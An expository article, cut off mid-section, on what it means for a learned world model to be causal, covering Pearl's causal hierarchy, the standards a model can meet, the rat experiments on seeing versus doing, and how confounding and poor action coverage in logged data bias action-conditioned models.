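# How to tell whether a learned world model is causal

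## Prediction, intervention and counterfactual: the background

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change. For example, it might predict the next image from a robot's camera, given what the camera has recorded so far. Engineers build world models mainly for planning. The robot runs several candidate plans through the model, compares the predicted results, carries out the first step of the best plan and then plans again. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them.

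The term "world model" now covers very different systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Both still start from an environment with a state s, in which the agent takes an action a and a transition kernel, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′. The agent usually sees only part of the state. Many world models are attempts to learn this kernel, or a workable substitute, from recorded data.

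A model can fit its recorded data very well and still mislead a planner, because planning requires knowing what a change would cause, and the data only show what occurs together. Definitions of a causal world model vary. *WhatIf* (2026), for example, requires predictions composed from the mechanisms by which objects influence one another. The testable core, however, is that the model correctly answers questions about interventions on the world's variables. A claim that a model is causal is incomplete unless it specifies the level of question and the range of interventions.

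### Three levels of question

The levels come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished seeing, doing and imagining. Take two variables, X and Y.

Prediction, written P(Y | X), is about the probability of Y among cases where X happened to take a certain value. No one intervenes in the system, and the probability can be estimated from a long enough record of past cases.

An interventional probability, written P(Y | do(X = x)), is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. A randomised drug trial measures such a probability because a coin flip, rather than a doctor or the patient, decides who gets the drug.

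A counterfactual concerns a particular event whose outcome is already known. For example, a patient took an aspirin and the headache went away. Would it have gone away without the aspirin? A trial gives the share of people who recover with and without aspirin, but we cannot observe what would have happened to this patient without it.

### Structural causal models

All three levels can be computed from one mathematical object, the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: the variables of interest, a set of background or noise variables, one function for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the noise. Each function has the form

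V := f(direct causes of V, noise of V)

and this single equation is the mechanism of V. The sign := marks an assignment that runs from right to left only. To generate one case, draw the noise and compute the variables in order, causes before effects. Repeating this many times gives the probabilities that an onlooker would record.

The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X := x and leaves every other equation and the noise distribution unchanged. X is now a constant, so if Y changes when x changes, the change must come through equations that take X as an input. The change in Y therefore counts as an effect of X and not just a correlate.

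Computing a counterfactual takes one more step than computing the effect of an intervention. We first infer which noise values are consistent with what happened, then replace the equation for X and recompute the outcome with those same values.

### The storm and the barometer

Let S be 1 if a storm is approaching and 0 if not, and let B be 1 if the barometer reads low and 0 if it reads high. A storm approaches with probability 0.3. The barometer has a fault that inverts its reading one day in ten, whatever the weather. As equations:

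S := U₁, where U₁ is 1 with probability 0.3

B := S if U₂ = 0, and 1 − S if U₂ = 1, where U₂ is 1 with probability 0.1

So the needle reads low with probability 0.9 if a storm is coming and 0.1 if not.

A low reading helps predict a storm. Of 1,000 typical days, 300 have a storm and 700 are calm. The reading is low on 270 of the stormy days and 70 of the calm ones, so a storm is coming on 270 of the 340 days with a low reading. Seeing a low reading therefore raises the probability of a storm from 0.3 to 270/340, or about 0.79.

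Now somebody forces the needle down with a finger. The equation for B becomes B := 1, the equation for S stays the same, and the probability of a storm is still 0.3. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give the general rule in terms of probabilities. The joint distribution here is a product of one factor per variable, P(S) × P(B | S), and an intervention on B removes the factor for B and leaves P(S). Storms follow only 30 of the 660 high readings, so a planner that wanted fine weather and relied on the correlation alone would hold the needle up and expect a storm less than 5% of the time, although the probability would still be 0.3.

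A counterfactual question is about a particular case. Suppose a storm came one Tuesday and the barometer read low. Would the storm still have come if someone had held the needle up? The observations imply that U₁ was 1 and U₂ was 0. With those values kept and the equation for B replaced by B := 0, S is still 1, so the storm would have come with probability 1. The interventional answer was 0.3 because it averages over all possible days, whereas the counterfactual uses the noise values from this Tuesday.

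Acting on the correlation is merely useless in this example, but it does harm in a medical case constructed by Bareinboim and colleagues. Patients who take a certain drug survive with probability 0.74 and those who do not with probability 0.32, yet giving the drug to everyone would yield 0.25 and withholding it from everyone 0.40. The doctors had been prescribing it mostly to patients with a natural resistance to the disease, whom it helps, and it harms the rest. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they received the drug. This counterfactual shows that the doctors had chosen well, which the averages for treating everyone and no one do not show.

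### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples gave the equations, but someone judging a learned model usually has only data, and several sets of equations can fit the same data. The table compares three that reproduce the barometer record exactly. The first is the model above. In the second, one fault makes the needle stick high on one storm day in ten, and a second, independent fault makes it drop low on one calm day in ten. In the third, the needle affects the weather. It reads low on 34% of days, and a storm follows with probability 0.79 after a low reading and about 0.05 after a high one.

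| Equations | Storm, after seeing a low reading | Storm, after forcing the needle down | Low reading even without the storm, on a day that had both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm drives needle, one inverting fault | 0.79 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Storm drives needle, two separate faults | 0.79 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Needle drives storm | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1 |

Observation alone can't rule out the absurd third model, but pressing the needle on a few dozen days would. No experiment can separate the first model from the second, even if we could start and stop storms at will, because in both models a low reading has probability 0.9 under a forced storm and 0.1 under forced calm. They differ only about what would have happened on a particular day if the weather had been different.

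The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, states that for almost all structural causal models, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Complete" here means the exact probabilities, as if from unlimited data, so more data from the same level or a larger network would not answer those questions.

"Almost all" means, technically, that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. A structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has probability 0 of being an exception. Similarly, a random point in a square has probability 0 of landing exactly on the diagonal, although the diagonal is part of the square. The exceptions are all between intervention and counterfactual. For example, if the barometer had no faults, so that B := S, experiments would settle every counterfactual about it. There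 are no exceptions between prediction and intervention, because for every structural causal model, another one matches all its observational probabilities but differs on some intervention.

The proof constructs a rival model for each step. For the step from prediction to intervention, one hidden noise variable can drive all the correlated variables, which preserves every correlation even though no variable affects any other. For the step from intervention to counterfactual, the construction swaps the responses produced by two noise settings with a small probability, in a way that leaves all the experimental averages unchanged.

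Causal inference is still possible, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem otherwise. The theorem covers all structural causal models, and an assumption rules some of them out. An answer is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. If we assume that the needle cannot affect the weather, the third row of the table is ruled out, and the answer 0.3 follows from the passive record alone. If we also assume that storms arise independently of the needle's faults, and that a needle that would read low in calm weather would also read low in a storm, then the last column has a single correct value, 0.1/0.9 (about 0.11), which neither of the first two models gives. Under stronger assumptions, passive data are enough to recover the whole model. Ibeling and Icard (2021) point out in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that this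 holds if every relation is linear, the noise is not Gaussian (not bell-shaped) and no two variables share a noise source.

In the same work, Ibeling and Icard show that any assumption strong enough to let experiments answer arbitrary counterfactual questions cannot be verified statistically, even with every conceivable experiment and unlimited data. Support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as physics or knowledge of how the system was built. So a claim that a network learned causal structure from passive video does not contradict the theorem. The network may well have learned the right equations, but its fit to the video cannot establish that, and whoever makes the claim needs to name the assumption it depends on.

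### Action-conditioned models and feature-based evidence

An action-conditioned model takes the current state and a chosen action as input and predicts the next state. In Zhu's version for partly hidden environments, the inputs are the action and the history of observations and actions, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the observations that actually came next. Some models predict the next internal representation instead of the next image, and the best-known design of this kind is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The action input lets a model predict what follows a particular action instead of averaging over whatever the agents in its data tended to do. Its output therefore looks like the answer to an interventional question, and sometimes it is. For example, if the training data include many occasions on which a robot pressed the needle at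 random, the model can learn that storms follow a press with probability 0.3. But Resani and Shi (2026) observe in *Do-JEPA* that nothing in the usual training objective separates what an action caused from what merely occurred alongside it. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) lists conditions under which what follows an action in the data matches what the action causes: the data must cover the actions in question, and there must be no confounder, a common cause of action and outcome. Even then, the guarantee covers only the agent's own actions. A model that predicts perfectly what follows a press on the needle may still be wrong about what a change in air pressure would do.

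Feature-based evidence comes from inside the network. A researcher either trains a probe, a small predictor that reads some quantity out of the network's internal activity, or steers the network by changing that activity to alter the output. *Counterfactual World Models*, for example, reads joint angles and positions out of the features of pretrained image encoders. Such a finding does not show that the network represents the world's causal structure. If a probe finds both the storm and the needle inside a forecasting network, the finding fits all three models in the table equally well, because each contains both. With steering, the researcher does change something and observe the effects, but the change is to the network's activity and not to the weather.

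### The "causal" in "causal transformer"

One common use of "causal" in machine learning has nothing to do with interventions. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). With a "causal mask", the computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. Without the mask, the network could look up the token it is supposed to predict. Hugging Face's guide *Causal language modeling* uses the term this way. The label is easier to misread when the sequence consists of actions and their results, as in *A Decision Transformer Approach to Grain Boundary Network Optimization* (2024), which applies a "Causal Transformer" to materials design.

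A causal transformer's mask guarantees only that later steps do not influence earlier ones. A barometer falls before a storm arrives, so a causal transformer trained on readings from an untouched barometer could respect the order of events and still forecast a storm whenever someone pressed the needle down. In some designs the mask does mean more. In *Mask2Cause* (2026), it encodes a learned graph of which variables influence which, and entries near zero suppress the contribution of the corresponding source. Calling the architecture causal does not show that such a graph matches the causal relations in the world.

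## What it could mean to call a world model causal

Researchers use "causal" in at least four senses when they describe a world model. Suppose a household robot has a model of a kitchen with an electric kettle. The model might correctly predict what happens when the robot presses the kettle's switch. It might also correctly predict what happens when anything else in the kitchen changes, such as when the power fails or someone pours ice into the water. It might be right about whether the kettle would still have boiled over last Tuesday if the robot had filled it less. Or it might contain separate parts for the switch, the heating element and the water, each of which works like its counterpart in the kitchen. Good evidence that a model is causal in one sense may not show that it is causal in the others, so the first step is to find out which sense a claim uses.

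### Four standards

The least demanding standard covers only the effects of the agent's own actions. Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, define a causal world model as one that approximates P(s′ | s, do(a)), the probability of each next state when the agent imposes action a. They contrast this with the ordinary conditional probability P(s′ | s, a). They also fault existing models for ignoring mechanisms and call for counterfactual reasoning, but a model could meet their definition without representing mechanisms or reasoning counterfactually. Reinforcement learning researchers, who study agents that learn from rewards, often use a similar standard. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, report that these researchers tend to define a world model narrowly, as a learned transition function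 plus a predictor of reward. A model fails the own-action standard if the agent takes an action within the range the model is claimed to cover and the results do not follow the predicted probabilities.

A stricter standard covers interventions on any variable, including those the agent cannot reach. Pearl's definition of a causal Bayesian network, a graph of variables with a conditional distribution for each, sets this standard. As *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) presents it, Pearl starts from the whole collection of distributions that interventions produce. The network is causal if dropping the conditional distribution of each variable under intervention reproduces every distribution in the collection. For two-valued variables, *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) specifies that the collection covers every combination of values for every subset of the variables.

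Even that collection omits "soft" interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes without cutting the dependence. Descaling the kettle, for example, makes the water heat faster, but the heating still depends on the element. For this reason, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) makes the family of admissible interventions an explicit part of the claim. One wrong prediction within that family counts against the model, even if it predicts the effects of the agent's own actions perfectly. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, explains how this can happen. A transition function need not determine how parts of the state affect one another at a single moment. If the window fogs up in the same time step as the water boils, a full record of what follows each press of the switch may not be enough to tell which caused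 the other.

Some definitions also require correct counterfactuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model entails the truth value or probability of counterfactual claims as well as the effects of interventions. Zidan and colleagues find that writers in the wider AI literature similarly describe world models as general-purpose simulators that support counterfactual reasoning.

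A model could fail only on counterfactuals, as the first two barometer models illustrate, and Nayebi gives a similar example with actions. Let the next state be 0 or 1, and let U be a fair coin toss with the same two values. In the first world, the next state is U whatever the action. In the second, it is U after action 0 and the opposite of U after action 1. In both worlds, each action leads to a 1 half the time. Suppose the agent chose action 0 and got a 1. Had it chosen action 1, it would have got a 1 in the first world and a 0 in the second. A model that gives the wrong answer fails the counterfactual standard, but only someone who knows the equations, such as someone who wrote the simulator, can tell that the answer is wrong.

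The most demanding standard requires separate parts inside the model to match the world's separate mechanisms. The definition in *WhatIf* is of this kind. The standard assumes that the mechanisms that generate the data neither influence nor carry information about one another, which *Do Finetti* (2024) states as the principle of independent causal mechanisms. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) attributes to Pearl the closely related assumption that mechanisms are autonomous, so that one can change while the others stay the same. A model fails this standard if it cannot be changed to represent a new heating element without also changing how it treats everything else.

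*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* leans towards this last standard. It separates world models meant for prediction, which researchers judge by the futures they generate, from those meant for understanding, which should expose the entities, relations and mechanisms behind the present situation. The Shanghai team puts understanding first and treats prediction as a way to test and refine that understanding.

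The four standards are not quite ordered by strength, because matching parts guarantee correct counterfactuals only if each part is a full equation with its noise term. If a part holds only a conditional distribution, such as the probability that the water boils when the element is on, the model can correctly predict the effects of every intervention and still not determine whether the water would have boiled last Tuesday had the element been on.

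### Must the answers come from the right structure?

Whether the mechanism standard belongs in the definition is debatable. On a functional view, a world model is causal if its answers to all the intervention questions are correct, while a structural view also requires those answers to come from modular mechanisms like those in the world.

Suppose someone with perfect knowledge of the kitchen compiles a lookup table that lists every intervention with the exact probability of every outcome, and a program finds the right row and prints it. This is a causal world model on the functional view, because it meets the own-action and any-variable standards by construction. With extra rows for what actually happened, it would meet the counterfactual standard too. It is not causal on the structural view, because no part of the table corresponds to the heating element. Most people will feel that the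 table doesn't understand kettles, but it is harder to say what it gets wrong.

One complaint about a table of outcome probabilities for every intervention is its size. In a kitchen with 20 two-valued variables, an intervention can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so the table has 3²⁰ rows, or about 3.5 billion, including the row for no intervention. Each row needs a probability for every outcome that its free variables can produce, which makes 4²⁰ numbers in total, or about 1.1 trillion. A structural model in which no variable has more than three direct causes and no two variables share a noise source needs at most 160 numbers, because each of the 20 variables needs one number for each of at most eight settings of its causes.

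But the table's size only tells us how much storage it needs. *The Causal Description Gap* instead measures the extra bits needed to specify the interventional answers for someone who already has the observational ones. The table contains no more information than the structural model, since the 160 numbers and a short program generate every row. Size does matter in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, which defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing resources. Under this definition, the table would not be a world model, because it compresses nothing. A functionalist can accept this, and agree that no real network could hold such a table, but still insist that the table's answers are causal knowledge.

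A better objection to the table is that it is hard to update when the system changes. Suppose someone installs a more powerful heating element. An engineer can update the structural model by editing one mechanism. In the table, every row that leaves the water's temperature free may now be wrong, which is a third of the rows, or about 1.2 billion, and the file contains no instructions for correcting them. The functionalist can reasonably reply that installing a new element is itself a soft intervention, which the table omitted. The table therefore fails on functional grounds once the family of interventions is wide enough. Adding the missing rows is only a partial fix, because the element's power can take any value and no finite table covers every value.

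Much of the dispute therefore depends on the range of interventions. Modular structure is the best available explanation of how a finite system could be right across a very wide range, but it is not the only possible one, since a network might reach the same answers through computations with no separable parts. Nayebi proves that agents that do well on tests grouped into separate blocks must show "informational modularity", which is a weaker property than its name suggests. It requires the agent's memory to distinguish any two histories that call for opposite, confident answers within a block, and a lookup table with one row per history would do that.

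The functional definition is more workable for judging a trained network, because experiments on the world can refute the claim that a model is causal in this sense, provided the claim names its family of interventions. The claim that the network contains matching parts is separate and needs evidence from inside the network. Memorisation is still a valid concern, as the structural view holds. A lookup table could also correctly answer questions that appeared in training, so a good test uses combinations of interventions that were not in the training data.

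### What counts as an intervention

Philosophers have argued for decades about what an intervention is. James Woodward gave the best-known account in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his interventionist theory, X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention must override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X and be independent of Y's other causes. It need not involve a person, so a falling saucepan lid that knocks the kettle's switch can qualify.

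In a 2007 essay on psychology, Woodward distinguished full causal knowledge from an "egocentric" grasp of causation. An animal might learn that pressing a bar brings food without realising that the food would also come if another animal, or a falling branch, pressed the bar. With full causal knowledge, it would understand that the relation holds whoever or whatever intervenes, and could learn it by watching and then use it by acting. The same distinction applies to world models. A model can perfectly predict what happens when the robot's own gripper presses a switch, and so meet the own-action standard, yet fail to predict what happens when a child presses it.

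Peter Menzies and Huw Price defend an agency theory of causation in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993). On this theory, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The standard objection is that "bringing about" is already a causal notion, so the definition is circular. They reply with a comparison to colour. We can explain "red" as what looks red to normal observers, because people learn what looks red from examples, before they have any theory of colour. They argue that everyone likewise knows from direct experience what it is to act.

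Another problem is that agents cannot manipulate some causes, such as the friction between continental plates that causes an earthquake. Menzies and Price answer that such cases resemble others that agents can manipulate, for instance in a laboratory model. Woodward objects that the resemblance has to be causal, which makes the account circular again.

Woodward's own definition also uses causal terms, as he admits, and he does not try to reduce causation to anything else. To check that an action intervenes on X, we need to know about other causal relations, such as whether the action affects Y by a route that bypasses X, but we need not already know whether X causes Y. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), Heckerman and Shachter count a decision as a direct intervention on a variable if all the decision's effects on other variables pass through that one. They note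 that whether a decision qualifies likewise depends on the causal relationships in the domain.

Some philosophers explain causation without starting from action. In a 2025 paper in *Synthese*, Papineau builds a theory of causation to explain why scientists can draw causal conclusions from probabilities without experiments, and then uses it to explain how causation and rational action are related.

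The circularity also causes problems when testing a model. Suppose the model predicts what happens when an intervention sets the water's temperature to 90°C. An engineer pours in hot water to check, and the prediction fails. A defender can reply that pouring also raised the water level, so it was never an intervention on temperature alone. The reply may be correct. But *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that under one natural-looking rule, no experiment can refute the model. The rule counts an action as a given intervention exactly when it produces the distribution that the model predicts for that intervention, so any mismatch disqualifies the action. The paper also proves that no rule avoids this circularity while satisfying four reasonable-looking requirements. The practical remedy is to write down, before the test, which physical actions count as which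 interventions.

### Intervention as ordinary conditioning

Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni, Benjamin Levinstein and Bruce Rushing go further and try to avoid treating intervention as a basic notion. Nayebi describes their manuscript, "A Bayesian Reduction of Causation" (2026), as an attempt to reduce interventional reasoning to probabilistic reasoning over a richer set of variables. In a talk on the project, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models* (2025), Mohseni responds to Bareinboim and colleagues, who took their hierarchy theorem to show that causal claims do not reduce to probabilistic ones. He argues that interventional propositions do reduce to probabilistic ones within the same structural causal models. He also announces a theorem in the style of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who showed that anyone who considers the order of a long series of coin tosses irrelevant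 must reason as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias.

In the barometer case, we could add a variable for whether a finger is holding the needle down. The effect of forcing the needle is then an ordinary conditional probability given that variable. Huber likewise argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* uses separate variables for the world after the intervention. On its account, the word "causal" in "causal Bayesian network" adds no mathematics, only the intention to use the network to predict interventions.

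The reduction may well succeed as philosophy, but the causal hierarchy theorem still limits what can be learned from observational data. A record made while nobody intervenes contains no cases of a finger pressing the needle, so the probabilities given a press have to come from experiments or from an assumption that takes the place of the causal arrow, for example that people press needles regardless of the weather and that pressing does not affect the weather.

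The reduction does show that a network trained only to predict conditional probabilities can be causal. An action-conditioned model includes the action as a variable, so its conditional predictions can also be correct interventional predictions if the data cover the actions and there is no confounder.

### Seeing and doing in rats

Psychologists have faced the same problem with animals, which cannot report what model they are using. *Causal reasoning in rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues, 2006) tested whether rats that had only observed a set of events could predict the result of intervening in them.

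*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) describes the design of the experiment. On each of six days, rats experienced three kinds of trial, four times each: a light followed by a tone, the light followed by ten seconds' access to sugar water, and a noise together with sugar water. (For some rats a click replaced the light, and the tone and noise swapped roles.) The light was a common cause of the tone and the food, while the noise was paired directly with food. No lever was present during this training.

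Then the experimenters put a lever in the cage. For some rats, each press produced the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in the next chamber that heard the tone at the same moments, whatever the partner did. The experimenters counted how often each rat poked its nose into the feeder during the tone. A rat that only hears the tone can infer that the light came on, and so expect food, but a rat that made the tone itself has no reason to infer the light. With the noise, it should make no difference whether the rat made it or only heard it.

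The results fitted this pattern. Of the 32 rats, 23 provided usable data. Five didn't learn the task, and equipment faults lost the data of four more. Rats that produced the tone poked less than rats that only heard it (F(1, 21) = 5.12, P < 0.05, where F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them). There was no detectable difference for the noise. The crucial test is the interaction, which measures whether the gap between doing and seeing was larger for the tone than for the noise. Its result was borderline (F(1, 21) = 4.31, P = 0.05).

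Another experiment with 40 rats compared the common cause with a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before food. A rat that produces the tone should still expect food if the tone leads to the light. From 10 to 20 seconds after the tone, the common-cause rats again poked less if they had produced it (F(1, 35) = 11.55, P < 0.01), while the chain rats showed no difference. The interaction was significant in that period but not during the tone. When both groups only heard the tone, the chain rats also poked less than the common-cause rats, which Blaisdell and colleagues could not explain. The chain rats' poking therefore had less room to fall when they produced the tone.

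*The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*, by Leising, Wong and colleagues, contrasts two accounts. An associative account predicts that the tone will make a rat expect food however the tone arises, whereas a rat with a causal model should discount the light as the tone's cause when its own lever press explains the tone. The case for causal reasoning rests on the fact that the lever never produced a tone during training, so the rats could not have learned from experience that no food follows such a tone.

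Dominic Dwyer, Jennifer Starns and Robert Honey challenged this in "'Causal Reasoning' in Rats: A Reappraisal" (2009), offering the simpler explanation that pressing the lever kept rats away from the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that rats that produced the noise still poked as much as those that only heard it, and that rats in the two tone conditions pressed the lever about equally often (21 and 19 times on average). The press counts are weak evidence, because a rat that produces the tone must be at the lever when the tone starts, while a rat that only hears it may be anywhere. The noise comparison is stronger, although the noise had accompanied food directly and may have drawn rats to the feeder strongly enough to overcome any interference from lever pressing.

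Later work did not settle the matter. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* reports a partial replication in which rats responded less at the feeder to a tone they had produced. But its detailed data fit neither the causal-model explanation nor response competition, and it attributes the effect to how the rats' motivational system for feeding organises their behaviour. Savanah, in *Can Rats Reason?*, reviews this line of research and four others and finds the case for rationality in rats unconvincing so far. Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011) themselves treat the rational causal model as a working assumption and do not claim that rats are rational.

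The rats' behaviour matched the causal prediction in the central comparison, and researchers still disagree about what produced it. A functionalist might not mind that disagreement, but the experiment tested a very small family of interventions, with one lever and one tone. Every intervention was also the rat's own action, so even on the most favourable reading the experiment tests the own-action standard, though unusually the rats had learned only by watching.

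## Does the model predict what its own actions would do?

The own-action standard requires P(s′ | s, do(a)), but training on a log gives an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), which is how often each next state followed when someone chose a in state s. The two can differ widely, and the model's error on the log does not measure the difference.

### When a log answers the question

Let u stand for everything that affects the next state but is missing from the model's input. Then

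P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ P(u | s, a) × P(s′ | s, a, u)

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(u | s) × P(s′ | s, a, u)

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set out the same pair of sums for expected reward. The sums differ only in how they weight u. In a log, the fact that someone chose a may be a clue about u, whereas an action imposed from outside carries no such clue.

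The two probabilities are therefore equal if P(u | s, a) = P(u | s), meaning there is no hidden confounder given the model's input. Once we know the input, learning which action was chosen doesn't help us infer the hidden causes of the outcome.

The other condition is coverage, which statisticians call overlap or positivity. Every action must have P(a | s) > 0 in every state where someone will ask about it. Otherwise the log contains no cases to learn from, and the network must extrapolate. If both conditions hold, a network that minimises squared error on unlimited data learns the average result of imposing each action, as *Counterfactual World Models* explains.

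Both conditions are guaranteed when the agent collected the data itself, chose its actions from the inputs the model sees, and gave every action some chance of being chosen. They can also hold for data someone else collected. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, give the example of Atari games, where a human player has no information beyond the game's picture and sound. The conditions are less certain to hold for driving logs. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022) distinguishes what the driver perceived, what the sensors recorded and what the trained agent will perceive, and points out that most methods for learning from logs assume all three are the same. Anyone judging a model trained on a log should ask who chose the actions and what they could see.

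If the log does record the confounder, Pearl's back-door adjustment corrects for it. With w for the recorded variables,

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ_w P(w | s) × P(s′ | s, a, w)

*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* requires that w contain no effect of the action and that it block every back-door path, meaning every route between action and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the action. For the effect of braking on collisions, w could include whether a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, but not the car's speed a second later, because braking works by changing that speed. Coverage is also harder to achieve, since each action now needs some chance of occurring at every value of w.

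### A hazard that the camera cannot see

Gasse and colleagues describe human drivers who have a wider view than the robot's camera. The drivers brake when they see someone waiting to cross, but the person enters the camera's view only when they step in front of the car. A robot that learns from a log of these drives may conclude that braking makes people appear, and that it can avoid hitting anyone by never braking.

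Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. A hazard that the camera misses is present at 20% of moments. Drivers brake with probability 0.9 if it is present and 0.1 if not. With the hazard, the risk of collision is 0.2 when braking and 0.8 when not. Without it, the risk is 0.01 either way. In 10,000 logged moments we would expect:

| | Braked | Collisions | Did not brake | Collisions |
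|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 1,800 | 360 | 200 | 160 |
| No hazard | 800 | 8 | 7,200 | 72 |
| Total | 2,600 | 368 (14.2%) | 7,400 | 232 (3.1%) |

In the log, braking looks more than four times as dangerous as not braking, because drivers mostly brake when they are already in danger. If the car always braked, the collision rate would be 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 4.8%. If it never braked, the rate would be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 16.8%. A planner that relied on the log would stop braking and predict collisions at 3.1% of moments, but the actual rate would be 16.8%. A longer log would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias.

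Adding the hazard to the log would solve this, since the adjustment formula then gives exactly 4.8% and 16.8%. But this works only because drivers sometimes failed to brake for a hazard. If they had always braked, the log would have no information about what happens when a driver doesn't brake for one.

In another example from Gasse and colleagues, both conditions fail. A light is red 60% of the time and green the rest. Button A opens a door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. For a colour-blind person, A works 60% of the time and B 40%. If the log comes from someone who sees the colours and always presses the right button, both buttons appear to work every time. Recording the colour would not help, because nobody ever pressed A on green.

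Confounding also causes errors in sequence models that generate actions as well as observations. *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 report on "delusions" in sequence models, describes agents that treat their own actions as evidence about the world. In the driving log, 69% of braking moments had a hazard. A sequence model that had just generated "brake" would therefore predict a hazard with probability 0.69, although the true probability is still 0.2. The remedy is to treat actions as interventions once the model has generated them. The problem does not arise when there are no hidden confounders.

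Other remedies need either extra data or extra assumptions. Gasse and colleagues fit one model with a hidden variable to both a confounded log and the agent's own trials. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, call ordinary model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" when an unobserved context influences the actions. They recover expected rewards from proxies, recorded quantities that carry information about the context, but the proxies must satisfy certain invertibility conditions.

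### Actions that the log barely contains

Poor coverage can mislead a model even when nothing is hidden. Suppose the state is a single number z, and the next state is

z′ = 0.9z + 0.5a

Suppose also that the behaviour policy, the rule that chose the logged actions, was a = −z plus noise of variance 0.01. Every action has some chance of occurring in every state, so both conditions technically hold. But under this policy, z′ equals 0.4z plus half the noise. If a model ignores the action and predicts z′ = 0.4z, its only error is half the noise, so its mean squared error is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. If someone raises the action by one unit, the true next state rises by 0.5, but the model's prediction does not change.

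If the policy had no noise, z′ = (0.4 + b)z + ba would fit the log equally well for every value of b. The true value is 0.5, but −0.5 would fit just as well, even though it makes the action push the wrong way.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same problem in trained networks. In one task, an agent must push a block to a target position, and in the expert runs used for training, the agent nearly always heads towards the block when it is far away. Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, swapped in other actions and measured how much the model's prediction changed. The prediction changed less in regions where the goal had left the experts little choice of action.

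Further experiments tested the models on new tasks, such as avoiding the block, that combined familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. Some of the networks received the true physical state instead of images, so errors in processing images could not explain their failures. Even these networks did worse whenever the new task required contact with objects, and their prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times as large as on the original task. They did much better in tasks without contact, probably because moving through empty space has much the same effect everywhere.

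This gap is dangerous in driving models. *ReSim* (2025) attributes the "consistently safe yet inaccurate" predictions of earlier models to training only on expert driving, and adds risky driving from a simulator to the training data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 real accidents. Each model received a frame from 0.5 to 2 seconds before the collision, along with the path the car actually took. Both often generated a future with no collision. The paper's explanation is that risky encounters in ordinary driving logs almost always end safely, because the drivers resolve them in time.

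The proposed remedy is to draw about half the training samples from an accident dataset in which most clips show crashes. The resulting model predicts imminent collisions better and produces relatively few false ones. But the accident videos were selected for how they ended, so crashes are far more common in the training data than on the road. The accuracy of the model's collision probabilities therefore needs a separate check.

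### A theorem with two margins

How much variation in the actions is enough? Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, answer this for a simplified JEPA. The world has a hidden state z, a list of numbers with a standard Gaussian distribution, which changes by

z′ = Az + Ba + noise

where A and B are fixed matrices. The learner sees only observations, which distort z in an unknown way but lose no information. It trains an encoder, whose output must also be standard Gaussian, together with a predictor that takes the encoded observation and the action and predicts the next encoded observation. The result depends on two margins, both set partly by the behaviour policy.

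The transition margin, ρ, is the variance that remains in the action once the state is known, measured in the direction where the action varies least. In the example above it is 0.01.

The representation margin, γ, concerns the encoder. Current states and actions predict some share of the variance in each direction of the next state. If the smallest share is λ_min and the largest is λ_max, then

γ = λ_min − λ_max²

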